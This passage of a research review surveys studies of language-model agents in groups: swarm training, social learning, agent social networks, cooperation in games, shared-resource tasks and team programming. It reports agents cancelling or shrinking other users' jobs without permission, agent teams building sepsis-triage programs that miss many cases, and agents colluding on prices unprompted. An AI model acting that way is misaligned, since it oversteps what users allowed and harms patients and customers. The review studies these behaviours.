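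The maze results only partly support the researchers' description of this organisation as emerging from training. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the agents on scripted demonstrations in which explorers announced their branches and reported dead ends, and the final swarms still used those two kinds of message. Four-agent swarms succeeded 85 per cent of the time after the demonstrations and 90 per cent after reinforcement learning. Without demonstrations, swarms succeeded about 14 per cent of the time and independent agents about 15 per cent. In the sorting task, agents learned without demonstrations to send everyone their number once, though their instructions included an example of such a message.

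The models were small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), and the researchers trained each version only once. Larger models might learn a division of labour that these could not.

### Copying from peers at equal cost

Several authors of the swarm study also tested agents that have separate goals but can learn from each other. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, define the benefit of social learning at a total cost C as

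performance of a social population at cost C − performance of a solo population at cost C.

The compute total includes every token the agents use, even those used to decide whom to copy. Both populations have the same number of agents, so any advantage of the social population can't come from having more agents searching.

In the simpler experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average rewards. Each agent could look at what one other agent had just chosen and earned. A simple algorithm without a language model benefited from looking, which shows that the information was useful. But three language models showed no statistically significant advantage over the same models learning alone for the same number of tokens, and one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about half as much reward per token when it could observe others.

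The agents usually copied good options. When a GPT-OSS-20B agent used a copied option, 93 per cent of the time it was better than anything the agent had found alone. But once agents could see a good option, they stopped looking for better ones. Another model spent so long thinking about whether to copy that it completed only 81 per cent of its turns, compared with 98 per cent when it worked alone. Correcting each problem separately did not make social learners reliably outperform solo ones.

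Groups of five agents then wrote, copied and revised skill files, which are written instructions for solving tasks. The models' weights never changed. GLM-5.3-Flash agents found useful instructions sooner when they could see their peers' work, but solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. With social learning, GPT-OSS-120B agents used about a third fewer tokens but were no more accurate. At equal cost, social learning gave neither model a clear advantage.

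Copying also reduced variety. By the end, the instructions used by the five GPT-OSS-120B agents in a social group traced back to an average of one early revision, compared with almost five among solo agents. This is a familiar problem with copying, which benefits the copier but leaves fewer individuals discovering anything worth copying.

GLM agents with exactly four opportunities to observe a peer reached a final accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher when these were spread throughout training than when they were all used early. Spreading them out gave peers more time to discover something useful. Better habits of social learning may therefore matter more for these models than access to each other.

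### A society that rarely replies

Much larger groups don't necessarily do better. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, has over two million registered agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents disguised as ordinary members to post 2,158 very difficult questions there. Only 0.19 per cent of the questions received a comment with the right answer. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent.

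Most of this gap arose because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 questions that received comments, four had at least one correct comment, while GPT-5.2 answered five correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. Those differences are too small to show that discussion made the agents worse, but they provide no evidence that a group outperformed its best member. Li and colleagues also removed explicit answers from the discussions and gave the remaining text to nine models, of which three improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

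The agents could use each other's information when they tried. In another test, the researchers posted 103 school-level mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Only ten posts attracted outside comments, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. Moltbook agents had no shared reward and no obligation to answer, so this tests whether collective intelligence appears by itself in a large population, not how well the same agents would do in an organised team.

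Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* that the structure of the network, rather than the ability of individual agents, limits what the agent society on Moltbook can do. They found that 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply, and that a few prominent agents attracted commenters who hardly interacted with one another.

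Their experiments support the weaker conclusion that the structure of a society matters. With 22 language models, their measure of how evenly agents took part depended on the network and not on the model, which is unsurprising because the researchers had fixed who could talk to whom. Under identical conditions, the share of agents that adopted a norm still ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model. More group discussion isn't always better, either. In simpler simulations, a norm that began with 5 per cent of agents spread to over 90 per cent when agents interacted in pairs, but to less than 2 per cent when they followed the majority in groups of three. Spreading a norm is also different from solving a problem that no member could solve alone.

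### Human text and checkable answers

Most of the capability of current language models probably came from training individual models, first on human text and then on tasks whose answers a program can check. Jha, Faria and colleagues themselves cite reasoning models as a case where reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes worked better than strategies designed by people. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason without a society of other agents. The judgment about where most capability came from is based on how developers trained the models, since none of these studies measures each source's contribution.

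Language models learn from human text, which is a product of social life. Evans and colleagues describe a model's parameters as a residue of human communication. This fits the cultural brain hypothesis, in which learners benefit from having a lot of useful knowledge to copy. But the benefit here comes from interaction among humans, and a model can learn from the resulting text without ever interacting with another agent.

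A stronger reply from Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues is that human data may become a bottleneck. Training a model naively on its own output tends to remove rare kinds of data and limit further learning, so they propose interactions between agents as a source of new data. But a single agent can also generate new data by attempting problems and learning from the answers that a program marks as correct. The case for social training is strongest where no such program exists and an opponent or partner provides the challenge.

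Games don't separate the two explanations well because they have both features. In Go, an opponent makes the task harder as the agent improves, and the rules determine who won. Researchers could test whether the opponent matters as a social partner by comparing an agent trained through self-play with a solitary agent whose tasks become harder at the same rate. If the solitary agent learned just as much, the benefit would come from a well-paced curriculum rather than from social interaction.

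### Telling a smarter agent from a better team

When Weis and colleagues trained agents with varied partners, the agents learned to judge those partners, which is an individual skill. A team that shares findings may solve more problems even if none of its members becomes more skilled. Its members may also do more than divide the work, for instance by correcting each other's errors or combining their ideas into ones that none of them would have had alone.

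To separate these possibilities, researchers could start from one model and train some copies alone and others in groups, using the same total computation. They could then run three comparisons, again with equal computation:

| What might have improved | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The individual | One group-trained agent against one solo-trained agent, on tasks that neither has seen |
| The group | A communicating group against the same number of solo-trained agents working independently |
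| More than the division of labour | A communicating group against solo-trained agents whose work a simple program divides |

In the maze, for example, a program could send each solo-trained agent to a different branch. If these agents did as well as the swarm, division of labour would be enough to explain the swarm's success. Jha, Faria and colleagues made a version of the first comparison, using the same kind of maze as in training. They also made the second comparison, but not the third.

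Researchers should also compare the group with a single agent given the group's entire token allowance, because this can change the result considerably. Jha, Faria and colleagues cite Avalon-M1, in which a chief-executive agent hires specialists. A single agent that could think for longer, using as many tokens as the whole organisation, recovered about three fifths of the organisation's gain.

OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows what a very large group of capable agents can accomplish, but not how much their interaction contributed. Measuring that would require the same comparison with how far these agents would have got if they had worked separately with the same amount of computation.

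## Do more capable agents cooperate more?

More capable language models don't reliably cooperate more. When cooperating doesn't benefit them, some newer models cooperate much less than older ones, but several of these newer models cooperate readily when it does. This roughly fits the evolutionary simulations by McNally and colleagues, in which larger networks varied more in how much they cooperated but weren't more cooperative on average. How much a model cooperates also depends heavily on which company trained it and the goal stated in its prompt.

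### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. GPT-4 scored best in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by defecting. If a partner defected once and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes.

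Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, then compared ordinary models with reasoning models. They ran each model 100 times in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and it cooperated this often:

| Ordinary model | Cooperated | Reasoning model | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
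| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same model with extended thinking | 96 |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison within Claude is cleaner, and it showed only a small effect. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through a group game step by step, and with 15 steps its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 per cent. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial these included ensuring its self-interest, so the steps may have changed its goal as well as giving it more time to think.

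In repeated games, o1 earned more than GPT-4o when they were in the same group, because it contributed less. But groups of only o1 earned 740 points on average, while groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pool, each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only about 0.23 to the contributor. Agents could also join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

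GPT-4o contributed about 14 tokens and Llama 3.3 70B about 19, compared with 5 for the reasoning model o1-mini and 9 for o1-preview, also a reasoning model. But the contributions of a third reasoning model, o3-mini, rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens on low to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. Its groups still earned least on the high setting, perhaps because they relied more on punishment, which takes three tokens from the target.

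*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison, with 25 models, 38 games and almost 52,000 trials. Reasoning made little difference here. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time with or without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27 to 29 per cent. Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, although the models were similarly good at coordination and strategic reasoning.

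A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over a similar series of releases. Comparisons with the largest models are less reliable. Most of these played each fixed strategy only once per game and never played another model, whereas the smaller models also played each other. The 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and large models could therefore be partly due to their different opponents.

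### When cooperation pays

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games.

The researchers then changed the games so that even a selfish player could benefit from cooperating. Some versions used repetition or reputation. In another, agents could delegate their decision to a mediator, which might cooperate only if everyone else had also delegated. Agents could also agree on a contract with payments that depended on what each did. In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, for example, a contract might require a defector to pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 3 instead of 5, less than the 4 each player gets when both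 cooperate.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column estimates what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more.

| Version of the game | All six models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | Not calculated |
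| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o earned the least of the six under repetition, mediators and contracts. This older model therefore cooperated more when defecting earned more, but benefited less from cooperation when cooperating earned more. This is close to the evolutionary prediction, but the evidence comes mainly from one old model, which sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* found that GPT-3.5, another older model, cooperated about half the time however large the benefit was relative to the cost.

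Reputation worked surprisingly badly, as agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, however, public messages about donors produced very high cooperation in several models. A verbal judgement may be easier for language models to use than a list of past moves, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to tell.

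### More memory, less cooperation

A longer memory often makes language models less likely to reciprocate, even though it should help an agent do so. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less when they saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw the last two rounds but only 21 per cent when it saw the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or higher.

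A long history includes old defections, and agents may keep retaliating for them. When the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long record of invented cooperation, much of the lost cooperation returned. Stopping the models from reasoning explicitly also often reduced the decline in cooperation.

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one of the games. With 80 rounds of history, the model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. But 98 per cent of the candidate examples with this style of reasoning ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

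Results also varied more from run to run with longer histories, although three runs per setting are too few to measure that variation well. In McNally and colleagues' simulations, selection had shaped how the networks used their memory, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' models had no training in these games.

### Do agents respond to their partners?

An agent can cooperate without taking much notice of its partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 3,950 games with five recent models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

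If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when p is below 0.5 and meet the target when p is above 0.5.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. When the risk was zero, contributing couldn't help anyone, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. The other four gave between 18 and 37 units each. Three of the models could usually work out which strategy earned more at each level of risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at every level.

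The models responded to their partners, but not always sensibly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. Qwen3-235B gave more to partners who gave nothing than to partners who gave the maximum. Grok 4.20 contributed another 16 units, on average, after generous partners had met the target.

Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always met the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the groups met it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Testing a model only with copies of itself would have missed this failure.

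People cooperate less when they are less likely to meet a partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56 per cent with fixed partners to 29 per cent with shuffled ones. Among the language models, the largest fall was 5 percentage points, and one model's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

The same question arises outside laboratory games on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. The agents discussed government, trade and mutual aid, and invented a religion with a lobster god. But only 4.1 per cent of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Almost 89 per cent of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment, and no thread went deeper than four replies.

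Zhang and colleagues call this an "illusion of sociality". They identified cooperation by keywords, so a post about mutual aid counted as cooperation whether or not anyone received help. The low rate of replies doesn't prove that the agents were unable to reciprocate, because an agent among thousands of strangers has little reason to reply to the same agent twice. Some of the activity also came from people. Agents were busiest during working hours in Europe and North America, and 13.7 per cent showed signs of coordination, such as similar names or duplicate posts.

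### Prompts, textbooks and training

Cooperation rates can reflect the instructions as much as the model. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, so defecting in a one-shot game was the correct way to follow the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models no goal. If newer models follow instructions better, they will look more selfish in the first study even if their behaviour without a stated goal hasn't changed.

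Huynh and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt. Removing moral language made little difference to most models at zero risk. Adding a statement that only the player's own payoff mattered reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4.

Models' training data also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and they may reproduce the recommended move from that data. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with neutral letters but kept payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the usual textbook numbers. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' study performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because it is so common in training data.

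The story around the game can matter too. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 cooperated in a one-shot dilemma between friends, reasoning that there would be no later chance to repair the friendship. But Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 stayed unforgiving when they presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. The language of the prompt can also have an effect. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o sometimes cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin.

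A model can learn cooperative habits from human text, and developers then train it to be helpful. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this later training may encourage models to contribute their share by default. That would fit Affonso's finding that models from the same company often behave alike, but differences between companies' data and model designs could also explain this. A better test would start with one pretrained model, vary only its later training and compare how the versions play. Liu and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B is a small step toward such a test.

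### One agent for everyone or one each

In ordinary use, agents may work for different people who share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one per user. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers needed to test and merge their code before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving another patient's appointment. For the first two settings, the table gives the share of the best possible value that agents achieved. For the clinic, it gives the share of cases in which agents booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced patient.

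| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

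Opus 5, the larger model, usually achieved more than Sonnet 5. But in two of the three settings in the table, the gap between the single agent and the team was larger for Opus 5 than for Sonnet 5. Greater capability improved the results but did not reliably make separate agents work together better.

The teams failed for different reasons. When the number of researchers sharing the budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so agents that left other users' jobs alone didn't always produce the better group result.

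In the meal and trip setting, the agent that completed the booking had almost always been sent the special request, but had the message in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent when the cases were rerun without the rule.

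The single agent knew what everyone wanted and served them all, so its advantage doesn't measure how selfish the separate agents were. Some of the fixes worked without changing whom an agent served. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95 per cent, above the single agent's.

Identical agents can also get in each other's way by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between shared resources. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers let the copies choose differently but did not make them more willing to cooperate.

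### Leaving safety to someone else

Agents that share a goal can still neglect a problem that no single agent has to solve. Srinivasan and Matthews asked teams with a project manager and eight programmers to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

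It couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 patients, all with sepsis, would average $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models.

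Srinivasan and Matthews attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members tended to finish their own part without testing the whole program, and were less likely to fix a problem when they found one. Across the models, a single agent's programs caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. The difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

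This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Another language model labelled the agents' behaviour from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. It had to quote evidence for each label, which should limit the bias. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Putting one programmer in charge of safety led to more testing and repairs, while the written requirements seem to have made agents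 more cautious in their own part of the work.

A lead also helped when Paliskara and colleagues' agents shared a computing budget. But agents working for unrelated users may have nobody with the authority to appoint one.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

The sepsis teams had no selfish members, yet their programs would have harmed patients. Srinivasan and Matthews also gave teams consulting projects, some of which involved predatory lending or evading sanctions. Better teamwork on those projects could do more damage.

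Collusion between companies is a clearer case, because the agents benefit from cooperating while their customers lose. Suppose two sellers' pricing agents play a donation game in which cooperating means keeping prices high. An agent that cooperates loses 1 in profit from missed sales and raises its rival's profit by 5. If both cooperate, each gains 4. But if customers lose 6 for each agent that keeps its prices high, they lose 12 in total, more than the 8 the sellers gain.

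*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) cites research in which language-model agents in competitive markets colluded and divided up the market without being told to. The conditions that help agents cooperate could also make collusion easier, leaving customers worse off than if the agents defected. Repeated meetings let sellers punish a rival that cuts its prices, and reputations help them choose reliable cartel partners.

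Training the two agents on their combined profit would make the problem worse, because each decision to keep prices high raises that profit by 4. If the reward also counted the customers' loss of 6, the same decision would lower the reward by 2, and training would favour lower prices.
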